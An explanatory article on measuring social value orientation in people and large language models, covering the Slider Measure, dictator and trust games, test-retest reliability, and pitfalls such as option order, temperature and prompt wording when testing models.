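# Do language models have stable prosocial dispositions that can be measured?

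## What a stable prosocial disposition would be

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a decision-maker gives to another's outcome relative to their own. Psychologists have measured it in people for decades, mostly by asking them to divide points or money between themselves and a stranger. Researchers now give the same tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know whether a model has a prosocial disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to give weight to others' outcomes across many situations.

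Results from one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, show why it is hard to say whether a model has a stable prosocial disposition. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked it to divide $100 with another player. It gave away $46.40 on average, while people in the same position give about $28. In another task, the model could send part of its $100 to a player who would receive triple that amount and might return some of it. It sent $16.40.

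The other player receives nearly the same amount in both games, because the $16.40 the model sends in one of them is tripled to $49.20. The large change is in how much the model keeps, which makes it look generous in one game and stingy in the other. Two numbers are not enough to tell which of several explanations is right. The model may have a stable disposition to leave its partner with about fifty dollars, or it may be less generous when the partner might cheat. The wording may also matter, if "divide" pulls a language model towards 50 and "send" does not.

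### A weight on another's outcome

The simplest way to write SVO down is as a sum:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here U is the value that the decision-maker places on an outcome, and w is the weight on the other person. With w = 0.3, someone would give up as much as 30 cents for the other person to gain a dollar. With w = 0, they ignore the other person. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) point out in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* that this narrow self-interest is itself one orientation. With a negative w, someone will pay to leave the other person worse off.

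An item from an older test shows how to infer the weight from choices. Van Lange, Otten and colleagues offered people three ways to allocate points in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations* (1997). The last three columns give U for three weights.

| Option | You get | Other gets | U if w = −0.5 | U if w = 0 | U if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 80 | 440 | 480 | 520 |
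| B | 540 | 280 | 400 | 540 | 680 |
| C | 480 | 480 | 240 | 480 | 720 |

People whose w is below −0.3, whom psychologists call competitive, choose option A because it gives them the biggest lead over the other person. People with a w between −0.3 and 0.3, the individualistic range, choose B, and people with a w above 0.3, where the prosocial range begins, choose C. The fourth type, altruists, care mainly about the other person's payoff (a w well above 1) and would also choose C, so this item cannot distinguish them from prosocials.

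It also can't show whether someone who chooses C wants the largest total or the most equal split, because C has both. The formula has no term for equality. When each dollar given is a dollar lost, the formula predicts that anyone with w below 1 will keep the whole $100 and anyone with w above 1 will give it all away. A deliberate near-even split requires another motive, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes.

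The four types divide up a continuous quantity for convenience. The Slider Measure, now the standard test, converts six choices of this kind into an SVO angle in degrees. A higher angle means the chooser gives more weight to the other person.

Van Lange and colleagues defined SVO as "stable preferences for certain patterns of outcomes for oneself and others". They had evidence that these preferences are stable in people, since earlier studies had retested participants two to six months later and found good agreement. Whether a language model's preferences are stable is in dispute. A stable disposition can still produce different behavior in different circumstances. For example, people are still considered prosocial if they tend to cooperate but stop when others fail to reciprocate.

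### The games

The three-option item is an elicitation test, a one-shot choice task designed to reveal a preference. The person choosing alone determines both payoffs. But much of the evidence on language models comes from economic games, and in most of these the payoffs also depend on what another player does.

- In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to hand to a recipient. The recipient has no move to make, so fear of retaliation cannot explain a gift.
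- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a fair offer can come from kindness or from caution.
- In the trust game, an investor sends money to a partner, and the experimenter multiplies it on the way, usually by three. The partner then decides how much to send back, if anything.
- In the public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. The group earns most when everyone pays in, but each member earns most by paying nothing.
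- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual defection.

Llama's $46.40 came from a dictator game and its $16.40 from the investor's side of a trust game. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) argue in *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists, that each game lets different motives affect players' choices. A dictator's gift reflects unconditional concern for the other player, while an investor's transfer also reflects beliefs about whether the partner is decent.

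Under this formula, an observer who infers w from the transfer alone can be badly wrong, because the transfer also depends on how much the investor expects back. An investor with w = 0 who expects to get back more than a third of the tripled money will send everything out of self-interest. An investor with w = 0.2 who expects nothing back will send nothing, despite caring more about the partner, because each dollar sent costs a dollar and is worth only 60 cents to the sender (3 × 0.2). Llama's low transfer may reflect pessimism about the partner as much as indifference.

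Even when beliefs about the partner play no role, a player with a fixed weight can be labelled prosocial on one task and not on another. Thielmann and colleagues illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, and 7 against 1 when only one player defects. With these payoffs, the formula favours cooperation only if w is above 0.5, whatever the partner does. A player with w = 0.4 would therefore choose the prosocial option in the three-option item but defect in the dilemma, even though w stayed the same. Raw levels of giving or cooperating in different games are not on a common scale, so a difference between them is weak evidence against a disposition.

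### How a model produces a choice

A language model writes one token (a word, a number or part of either) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs.

Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer. Zhang and colleagues took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged those amounts, weighted by probability. The $46.40 is thus an average over answers the model might have given. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to the Slider Measure. It adds up the probabilities of all possible sets of six choices to get a distribution of SVO scores, rather than the single score a person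 gets from taking the test on paper.

Those odds depend on the model's training and on all the text that comes before the answer. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many kinds of character during pretraining, as it learns to predict text from books, websites and conversations. Post-training, which shapes how the model answers and behaves, then refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users meet by default. On this account, asking how generous a model is mostly means asking how generous the Assistant is.

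The text before a model's answer, even a single word of it, can change the model's character. Companies that build on a model usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation. It may include a persona prompt, which tells the model what character to play or what preferences to act on. When Zhang and colleagues told Llama that it was "a selfish decision maker", its average gift in the dictator game fell from 46.4% to 22.1%. The word "generous" raised it only to 49.1%, so the default character was already close to the generous one.

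Ordinary conversation can also move a model away from the Assistant character. The AI company Anthropic tracked the internal activity of three open models through thousands of simulated conversations. Coding sessions kept the models close to the character, but therapy-style talk and philosophical questions about the models' own nature steadily drew them away. Anthropic's researchers concluded that these models are "only loosely tethered" to the role.

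### What a score has to survive

Psychologists ask several things of a test before they trust its scores, and each has a counterpart for models.

Reliability is how consistent scores are when a measurement is repeated. When 46 people took the Slider Measure twice, a week apart, Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.915 between the two sets of angles, where the maximum is 1.

Cross-context consistency is the degree to which a model's level of prosocial behavior, or its rank among models, stays the same when the situation changes. Suppose three models give 50%, 40% and 30% in a dictator game, then send 30%, 20% and 10% respectively in a trust game. Their levels drop but their ranking stays the same, so you can tell from either game which model is most generous in the other.

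Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is named after. A model that always picked the first option on the list would get the same score every time, so the score would be perfectly reliable, but it would measure the position of the options instead of a social disposition. One way to check validity is to test whether scores predict the behaviour they should. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.239 between the SVO angle and cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma among 100 people. This correlation is modest, and it would be unfair to demand a much stronger one from models.

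### Three hypotheses

If models have a general prosocial disposition, a model that gives high weight to others in one setting should do so in the next, or at least keep its rank among models if the weights change. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offers some evidence that models can have lasting preferences. It had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. It found stable preferences, including an aversion to tedium, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. But these preferences were about a model's own work, and a model could consistently avoid dull tasks without having a settled attitude to other people's money.

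A more complicated possibility is a context-dependent profile, in which choices repeat within a setting but differ between settings. A person, for example, may be reliably generous with friends but hard-nosed at work. Personality psychologists argued for years over whether character or situation drives behaviour, and largely concluded that both do. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) models behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise. In people, most variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person from one moment to the next, so variation alone is not evidence against a disposition.

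*Social Priors* (2026) compared models trained to be prosocial with models trained to be antisocial in simulated trust games. When the models had no record of the partner's past behaviour, the prosocial ones sent more to strangers and to users of AI assistants. When the partner was a device with a record of ten reciprocal exchanges, the two groups sent nearly the same amount ($8.90 and $9.00). Training had changed how the models treated certain partners, which a single number for willingness to give would not have shown.

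The sceptical hypothesis is that the score is a prompt artefact, produced by the prompt's wording, order or format. If so, choices should shift with changes that ought to be irrelevant, such as listing the same options in reverse. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites several earlier studies that give good reason to suspect this, in which models' judgements shifted with option order and surface form. The size of the effect may differ greatly between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between sooner and later rewards under eight framings. Some models' preferences moved by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely moved.

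A profile is hard to tell from an artefact, because in both cases the model's choices change when the prompt does. To distinguish them, researchers have to decide which changes to the prompt should matter. Reversing a list plainly should not and replacing a trustworthy partner with a known cheat plainly should, but many changes are less clear. An instruction to be selfish is an awkward case, because a model that obeys it is doing what assistants are meant to do, and its obedience reveals little about how it behaves without the instruction. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) raises the same problem for personality, since it is unclear whether a model that behaves differently across conversations under the same personality prompt is inconsistent or is sensitive to context in the way people are.

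The model itself may also change between tests. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), the rate at which model agents gave to partners they knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, under an unchanged model name. Some effects persisted. For example, a report about the current partner still reduced giving. The paper attributes such drift to the fact that commercial models can change behind the same product name, so a failed retest may mean that the researcher has unknowingly tested two different models.

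Each hypothesis can also be partly true, so it may be more useful to ask how much of the variation in choices comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

### Why a deployer would care

In people, SVO helps to explain behaviour in negotiations and in disputes over shared resources. Suppose a manufacturer has a model negotiate with its suppliers. The "own payoff" in the formula is then the manufacturer's, so the manufacturer pays for any weight the model gives to a supplier's payoff. An agent with w = 0.3 would accept a late delivery that cost its client $250 if the delay saved the supplier $1,000. Some clients would welcome that because it helps the relationship, and others would be angry. An agent with w = −0.3 would spend the client's money to hurt the supplier, which hardly anyone wants.

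What the manufacturer should do depends on which hypothesis is right. If models have general dispositions, it can compare published SVO scores and choose the model that suits it. If they have context-dependent profiles, a score from a points-dividing task may not predict how a model haggles over delivery dates, so the manufacturer has to test the model in negotiations like its own. If the scores are mostly prompt artefacts, it has to test the model with its exact system prompt, and test again after every edit. Even that may not be enough in a long negotiation, because the supplier writes much of the text the model reads before making an offer.

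## The Slider Measure and how well it works on people

The Slider Measure asks someone to divide points between themselves and a stranger six times, each time by choosing from a list of nine options. One list starts at 100 points for the chooser and 50 for the stranger, written (100, 50), and continues through (94, 56), (88, 63), (81, 69), (75, 75), (69, 81), (63, 88) and (56, 94) to (50, 100). In this list, each point the chooser gives up goes to the stranger, so the choice is a dictator game in which neither player can end up with less than 50.

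The other five items use different trade-offs between the chooser's payoff and the other person's. Murphy and colleagues started from four allocations, each preferred by one ideal type: (50, 100) by an altruist, (85, 85) by a prosocial, (100, 50) by an individualist and (85, 15) by a competitor. Four allocations make six pairs, and each item is a straight line of options from one member of a pair to the other.

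The table gives the two ends of each list, in the order that *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* used with language models. The last two columns show what two imaginary people would choose, one who wants the payoffs to be as equal as possible and one who cares only about their own points.

| Item | First option (self, other) | Last option | Equality seeker | Individualist |
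|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 | 100, 50 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 | 85, 15 |
| 5 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 85, any |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 |

The items differ in how much the chooser must give up to help the other person. In item 6, giving up 15 points brings the other person 35, while in item 3, giving up 35 brings them only 15. In item 2, both people do best at (100, 50), so only someone willing to give up points to hurt the other would choose the opposite end. In item 5, the chooser gets 85 points whatever they do.

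### From six choices to an angle

To score the test, researchers average the points the chooser kept and the points they gave, then subtract 50 from each average:

SVO angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

The formula subtracts 50 because the four ideal allocations lie on a circle centred on (50, 50). The angle is the direction from that centre to the chooser's average allocation, and it rises as the other person gets more relative to the chooser.

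The equality seeker keeps 82.2 points on average and gives 74.7, so the score is arctan(24.7 / 32.2), or about 37.5 degrees. The individualist keeps 92.5 on average. How much they give depends on item 5, where they keep 85 points whichever of the nine options they choose. If they choose (85, 85), they give 55.8 on average and score +7.8 degrees. If they choose (85, 15), they give 44.2 and score −7.8. Two people with identical preferences can therefore score almost 16 degrees apart.

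Someone who wants the largest total has no reason to prefer any option in item 1, because every option adds up to 150, so their score can be anything from 37.1 to 52.9 degrees. That range includes the equality seeker's 37.5, so the six items can't separate a preference for equality from a preference for large totals. Murphy and colleagues wrote nine optional items that can. Among 79 people who chose prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to pure equality seeking and 45% to maximising the total. A researcher who gives a model only the six main items won't know which of these two groups its choices resemble.

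A perfect altruist scores 61.39 degrees and a perfect competitor −16.26. Murphy and colleagues put the boundaries between categories halfway between neighbouring ideal types. For example, the boundary at 22.45 is the midpoint between the individualist's highest score, 7.82, and the total maximiser's lowest, 37.09.

| Category | SVO angle |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° |
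| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | below −12.04° |

They recommend using the angle itself where possible, since categories discard a substantial amount of information.

The angle is not a direct reading of w, the weight in the formula U = own payoff + w × other's payoff. Someone who strictly follows that formula will always choose one end of a list, because every step along it costs them about the same and gives the other person about the same. They can get only a few different scores, which follow from the prices in the six items:

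| Weight on the other person (w) | SVO angle |
|---|---|
| below −0.43 | −16.3° |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.8° |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.8° |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.1° |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.9° |
| above 2.33 | 61.4° |

The score is 28.6 when w is between 0.41 and 0.43. If w rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the score doesn't change, so a chooser whose preferences have changed a lot can look stable on this test. If w rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the score jumps by 29 degrees, so a chooser whose preferences have barely changed can look unstable.

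Real people also choose options in the middle of the lists, so their scores are more spread out, but they still cluster. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82, and later samples have peaks near 8 and 35. A person can score 35 by making the same choices as the equality seeker except in item 4, where they choose (68, 58) and finish slightly ahead of the other person instead of slightly behind.

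### A chooser with no preferences

The scores below are for a chooser who ignores the payoffs and always takes the option in the same position on each list. They are an original calculation that applies the formula to the lists printed in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*.

| Rule | Mean to self | Mean to other | SVO angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
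| Always the first option | 78.3 | 66.7 | 30.5° | Prosocial |
| Always the middle option | 80.3 | 62.8 | 22.9° | Prosocial, barely |
| Always the last option | 81.7 | 58.3 | 14.7° | Individualistic |

A chooser with no social preferences can thus get a fairly high prosocial score. If every list were reversed, the first chooser would make the same choices as the third, and its score would fall by about 16 degrees. This matters for language models because the order of the options affects some models' choices.

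Choosing at random gives about 23 degrees on average, close to the boundary between individualistic and prosocial. Some human samples have a similar average. For example, *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 23.9 degrees among American online workers. A model whose average is similar to a human one may therefore be choosing at random.

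Two checks can catch these empty scores. The first is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Each item is a choice between two of the four ideal allocations, so the six choices imply a ranking. The chooser who always takes the first option prefers the altruistic allocation to the competitive one (item 4), the competitive to the individualistic (item 2), and the individualistic to the altruistic (item 1). These preferences form a circle, so the chooser fails the check. Always taking the last option produces the same circle in reverse.

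Always taking the middle option favours neither end of any list, so the answers show no circular preferences. A second check detects this pattern by measuring how far the average allocation is from the centre at (50, 50). Consistent choosers of every ideal type are at least 40 points away, while the three rules in the table all give distances of about 33. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) discards any set of answers with a distance below 35.

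Neither check detects a chooser who has real preferences but lets position break ties. An individualist who takes the first option when options tie will score +7.8, or −7.8 if the researcher reverses the lists, and will pass both checks each time. A total maximiser with the same habit would move from 37.1 to 52.9. So a shift of 10 or 15 degrees after a reversal doesn't by itself show that a model lacks preferences. Researchers need to see which items changed. A change only in item 5 fits an individualist who is indifferent there, but changes in items 3, 4 and 6 are much harder to explain this way.

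### Older tests

The Slider Measure had two main predecessors. The Triple Dominance Measure has nine items with three options each, like the item described earlier that offers the chooser 480, 540 or 480 points. It classifies someone as prosocial, individualistic or competitive if they choose that type's option at least six times, and otherwise leaves them unclassified. The ring measure offers 24 choices between two allocations, such as (100, 80) or (60, 0), and scores each person as an angle.

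Murphy and colleagues compared all three by testing 56 students in three sessions a week apart.

| Test | Items | Options per item | Same category on retest | Correlation on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple Dominance | 9 | 3 | 70% | none (categories only) |
| Ring | 24 | 2 | 68% | 0.599 |
| Slider | 6 | 9 | 89% | 0.915 |

The comparison slightly favours the Slider Measure, because the students waited two weeks between ring tests and only one between Slider tests. But even within a single test, 98% of the students gave transitive answers on the Slider Measure, while only 55% gave consistent answers on the ring.

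Triple Dominance does have one advantage for testing models. Its designers varied the order of the three options across the nine items, so someone who always picks the first option should end up unclassified. The Slider Measure would classify the same person as prosocial unless the researcher ran the extra checks.

The two tests also give different results for many real people. In *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions who had taken both. Triple Dominance could classify 6,672 of them, and the Slider Measure put 69.6% of these in the same category. Because people don't always get the same result when they retake either test, the highest agreement one could expect was about 80%. Agreement ranged from 48% in South Africa to 81% in Switzerland.

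Competitors account for over a third of the disagreement. Triple Dominance identified 913 competitors, but the Slider Measure classified 532 of them as individualists and 215 as prosocials. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the Slider Measure's items. Competitors and individualists prefer different options only in items 2 and 5, so they should make the same choices in the other four.

The sacrifice needed to reduce the other person's payoff probably contributes as well. In a typical Triple Dominance item, a competitor gives up 60 points to reduce the other person's payoff by 200, which is worthwhile for anyone with w below −0.3. In item 2 of the Slider Measure, they have to give up 15 points to reduce it by 35, which requires a w below −0.43. A mildly spiteful chooser with w = −0.35 is therefore a competitor on Triple Dominance but an individualist on the Slider Measure. This is a serious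 weakness for testing whether a model might harm others at some loss to its user, because the Slider Measure offers few opportunities to detect such behavior.

The rest of the disagreement looks more like noise. 647 people came out as prosocial on Triple Dominance but individualistic on the Slider Measure, and 606 came out the other way. If it were simply easier to score as prosocial on one test, most of the disagreements would go in one direction.

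### How well scores repeat

Larger studies have not matched the correlation of 0.915 that Murphy and colleagues found among their 46 students.

| Time between tests | People | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one hour | 124 | 0.72 | cited by de Matos Fernandes and colleagues |
| One week | 872 | 0.79 | cited by de Matos Fernandes and colleagues |
| One to five months | 495 at the start | 0.66 to 0.84 | de Matos Fernandes and colleagues |
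| Two years | 451 | 0.64 | Frei and colleagues |
| Four years | 397 | 0.58 | Frei and colleagues |

One small study found a much lower correlation than any of these. The test-retest correlation was 0.75 among 155 Argentine students who played without pay, but only 0.35 among 62 who played for money. Nobody has explained the gap convincingly, and a sample of 62 may be too small for a reliable estimate.

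The third row comes from a panel representative of the Dutch population. Its members took the test every month from January to June 2021, with hypothetical points. Among the 230 who completed all six rounds, the intraclass correlation was 0.78, so about 78% of the variation in scores was between people and the rest was within the same person from month to month. The average change from one month to the next was 3.4 degrees, and more than half of the changes were smaller than one degree.

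Even so, about 12% of people switched category each month. Those near the boundary at 22.45 switched most often, because a small change in their choices could move them across it. Studies that report only whether a model is "prosocial" or "individualistic" will have the same problem.

De Matos Fernandes and colleagues calculated these figures after excluding the roughly 14% of responses that failed one or both consistency checks. When they raised the minimum distance from 35 to 40, the intraclass correlation rose to 0.90, but only 103 people remained. Comparing a model with the human figure of 0.78 would be unfair to the model unless the same exclusions were applied to its responses.

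The two longest intervals come from Frei and colleagues' panel of 1,009 Americans, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took the test six times between November 2015 and December 2019. The correlations compare people's ranks, and they show that the people who were more generous at the start were mostly still the more generous ones later. The panel as a whole became slightly more selfish, by about 0.6 degrees a year.

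A good part of the decline to 0.58 must be noise in the test, because the same panel's correlation was only 0.79 after a week, when few people's values can have changed much. If 0.79 is the test's reliability, the standard correction for noise (0.58 / 0.79) gives a four-year stability of roughly 0.73 for the underlying orientation.

Frei and colleagues also had their panel play single games. The correlation between choices made two years apart was 0.45 for the dictator game and 0.33 for the prisoner's dilemma, well below the Slider Measure's 0.64. A single choice is noisier than the Slider Measure's average of six. Much of the evidence on language models comes from single games like these, in which even people aren't very consistent. Personality questionnaires did better than the Slider Measure, with agreeableness showing a correlation of 0.68 over four years in a separate study.

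Answers to some of the six items were more stable than others. Over four years, the correlation was 0.55 for the item between the altruistic and competitive allocations (item 4), but only 0.24 for the item between altruistic and prosocial (item 3) and 0.31 for the item between individualistic and competitive (item 2). People seem to have settled views on whether to take a stranger's interests into account, but less settled views on exactly how much.

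### How well scores predict cooperation

Most research on whether SVO predicts behaviour uses social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined the results of 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. If half of the players were prosocial and half of all players cooperated, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 65% of the prosocial players cooperated, compared with 35% of the others.

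The correlation was 0.23 in studies that paid participants according to their choices and 0.39 in studies that didn't. Perhaps people find it easier to act on their stated values when it costs them nothing. Language models never receive the money, so the unpaid studies are arguably the closer comparison.

But both numbers may be too high. Renkewitz, Fuchs and Fiedler (2011) reanalysed the same 82 studies in *Is there evidence of publication biases in JDM research?* and found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. The average correlation was 0.35 in published studies and 0.21 in unpublished ones, and no published result was clearly non-significant. Their most conservative correction reduced the overall correlation to 0.16, which would mean that SVO explains about 2% of the variation in cooperation. They still thought it safe to conclude that the relationship is positive,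 and almost all the unpublished studies also found a positive correlation.

In a later meta-analysis, *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.317 between SVO and cooperation across 39 studies with 5,521 participants. Cooperation correlated about twice as strongly (0.626) with how much cooperation players expected from their partners, which helps explain why the link with SVO is modest. Prosocial people also expect more cooperation from others. In their model, SVO's indirect effect through these expectations accounts for 0.121 of the 0.317, leaving a direct effect of 0.196.

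This split assumes that expectations influence cooperation, but people might also adjust their stated expectations to justify what they did. Still, even individualists and competitors cooperated much more when they expected their partner to cooperate (a correlation of 0.581). A researcher who wants to predict a model's behaviour in a social dilemma should therefore give it the Slider Measure and also ask it how likely its partner is to cooperate.

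Most of the studies in these meta-analyses used older tests. Six studies in Pletzer and colleagues' dataset, all unpublished at the time, used the Slider Measure. Their correlations with cooperation ranged from 0.16 to 0.30, with an average of 0.20 when weighted by the number of participants. This is close to the 0.239 that Murphy and colleagues found in a single prisoner's dilemma. Since the six studies were not subject to selection for publication, 0.20 is probably the best available estimate of the Slider Measure's correlation with cooperation.

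People's moves are so inconsistent that no test could predict one move in one game very well. Slider Measure scores also relate to behaviour outside social dilemmas. In a study by Liu and colleagues, participants chose first from sets of products in which one item was unique, such as one orange cap among three blue ones. Taking a blue cap leaves the next person a choice of colour. People whom the Slider Measure classified as prosocial left that choice open 66% of the time, compared with 57% for individualists and 46% for competitors. The angle predicted this behaviour better than either test's categories.

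A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between a model's SVO angle and its cooperation in a game would be normal by human standards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the usual significance level, a study needs about 190 participants if the correlation is 0.2 and about 85 if it is 0.3. If each model counts as one participant, a study of eight or even thirty models could easily miss a link as strong as the one in people.

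## Giving the test to a language model

A researcher who gives the Slider Measure to a language model has to make three decisions, each of which can change the score: whom the model is choosing for, how to turn its output into six choices, and whether the points will be worth anything.

### Choosing, predicting and advising

A prompt can ask a model to choose for itself or to predict what a person would choose. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* used both kinds of prompt. One told the model it was a participant in an experiment and should make the choice it most preferred. The other told the model it was an expert in predicting human decisions and asked what a participant would prefer. A model can answer the two differently without contradicting itself, because an expert who knew that American online workers average 23.9 degrees should predict choices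 near that figure, whatever the expert's own preferences. GPT-5.4, one of the eight models tested, scored as self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted a participant's choices.

A model can also act for someone else. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford, compared this with a model choosing for itself. The study gave ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a dictator game in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps everything, so a selfish Player A has no reason to offer anything. One prompt asked the model to advise Player A, another to play Player A, and a third to divide a pot with the user. The table gives the shares that the study's regressions imply for seven of the models.

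| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 look similar when they play Player A, but as advisers, Scout recommends giving away almost nothing and OLMo 2 recommends giving away half. A company looking for an agent to negotiate for it would care most about the advice, which it could not have predicted from the other two columns.

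### From text to choices

The eight-model SVO study had models answer without reasoning first and calculated scores from their probabilities for the digits 1 to 9. It had access to only the five most likely tokens, so it assigned zero probability to at least four of the nine options on every list. This hardly matters for a model that concentrates its probability on two or three options, but it would distort the score of one that spreads it widely. The method also can't be used on models whose makers hide the probabilities or don't let users switch reasoning off.

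When a model reasons first, the probability of the final digit depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the researcher has to collect many complete answers and count them. This takes more computation, but it's closer to how people use models for serious work, and reasoning may well change the choices. Phi 4 advised Player A to give away 52%, while two versions of it that Microsoft had trained to reason advised 30% and 35%.

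Written reasoning also shows whether the model has understood the task. In *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) print an exchange in which they told a model to be altruistic and gave it the list where the chooser gets 85 points whichever option it picks. The model could have given the other person 85 as well, but it chose (85, 50), which gave them only 50. It explained that it was giving the other person 85 and keeping 50 for itself. Without that explanation, the model would seem to have denied a stranger 35 points for no gain.

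Such mistakes are common in weaker models. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) had ten models play dictator games and report the results. The reported amounts added up correctly in 96% of trials with Llama 3.1 70B but in only 5% with Qwen2.5 7B. In the eight-model SVO study, three models passed a comprehension test for another game less than 23% of the time. If a model confuses the two players' payoffs, its score doesn't measure its social preferences.

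Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks among possible tokens. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to (75, 75) and 40% to (100, 50). It chooses the equal split 60% of the time at temperature 1, 98% of the time at 0.1, and always at 0. A low temperature therefore hides how close the two probabilities are, and a slight rewording that turned the 60% into 40% would reverse nearly every answer. Repeated trials are also less informative at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials at temperature 0.1, where ten matching answers are weak evidence of a strong preference.

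Experiments don't use a standard temperature. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments and found that three used temperature 0 and five used 1. Two others tried several temperatures and found no significant differences. Ma did find significant differences, with higher temperatures associated with larger gifts from Llama models but smaller gifts from GPT-4o.

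Researchers also have to choose between using one conversation for all six lists and starting a fresh one for each. In a shared conversation, the model reads its earlier answers before choosing again, so it may be consistent only because it is continuing a pattern. This is closer to the human test, since people also remember their earlier answers. Fresh conversations are a harder test of a disposition, because the model can't see what it chose before. Putting all the questions in a single prompt can also affect consistency. When Wang and colleagues asked for 25 decisions at once instead of one at a time, two small models became less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not.

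### Pretend money and familiar games

Most experiments on models involve no real money. Of the 12 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described a payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for some tasks. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, the SVO prompts included the statement that the model's choices would determine both participants' "earnings", though a model can't collect any. Some older models objected to this kind of pretence, and one replied that it could not "accept tokens as payment". Only four of the 12 experiments reported how many invalid answers they discarded. If a model refuses mainly when a choice looks selfish, leaving out its refusals will distort the score.

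The size of the pretend payment often makes little difference to a model's choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) had GPT-4o play six versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Raising the value of a point from $50 to $5,000 changed its average choices by at most four percentage points. The size of the pot also hardly mattered in Cook and colleagues' games. This could mean that the models' preferences are stable, or that the models ignore the stakes because the payments aren't real.

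Models may also have seen the test before. The Slider Measure's items have been in print since 2011, and the dictator game is older. Cook and colleagues found that models often referred to the academic literature when explaining their offers. If a model recognises the game, its answer may reflect what people usually do or what a textbook recommends rather than its own preference. To make recognition less likely, researchers can change the numbers while keeping the same trade-offs, or describe the game as something else. Some argue instead for telling the model all about the experiment, because it has to fill in any missing information and may do so differently in each condition.

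### Whose payoff is it?

Points are worth nothing to a language model, because it has no bank account and keeps nothing when the conversation ends. The SVO formula therefore seems to have no value to use for "own payoff". When a person gives up 15 points so that a stranger gains 35, the sacrifice shows how much they value the stranger's gain. A model that gives up 15 points sacrifices nothing, so its choice can't show how much weight it gives to anyone's payoff.

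Models evidently answer as if their own points were worth having, contrary to what this objection predicts if taken literally. A chooser who has no use for points but cares even slightly about the other person would give away as much as possible every time, scoring 61.4 degrees on the Slider Measure. In the eight-model SVO study, every average fell between about 8 and 37 degrees. A chooser who cares about neither player could land in that range by picking at random, but random choice doesn't explain why Gemma 3 always kept the whole pot in the dictator game.

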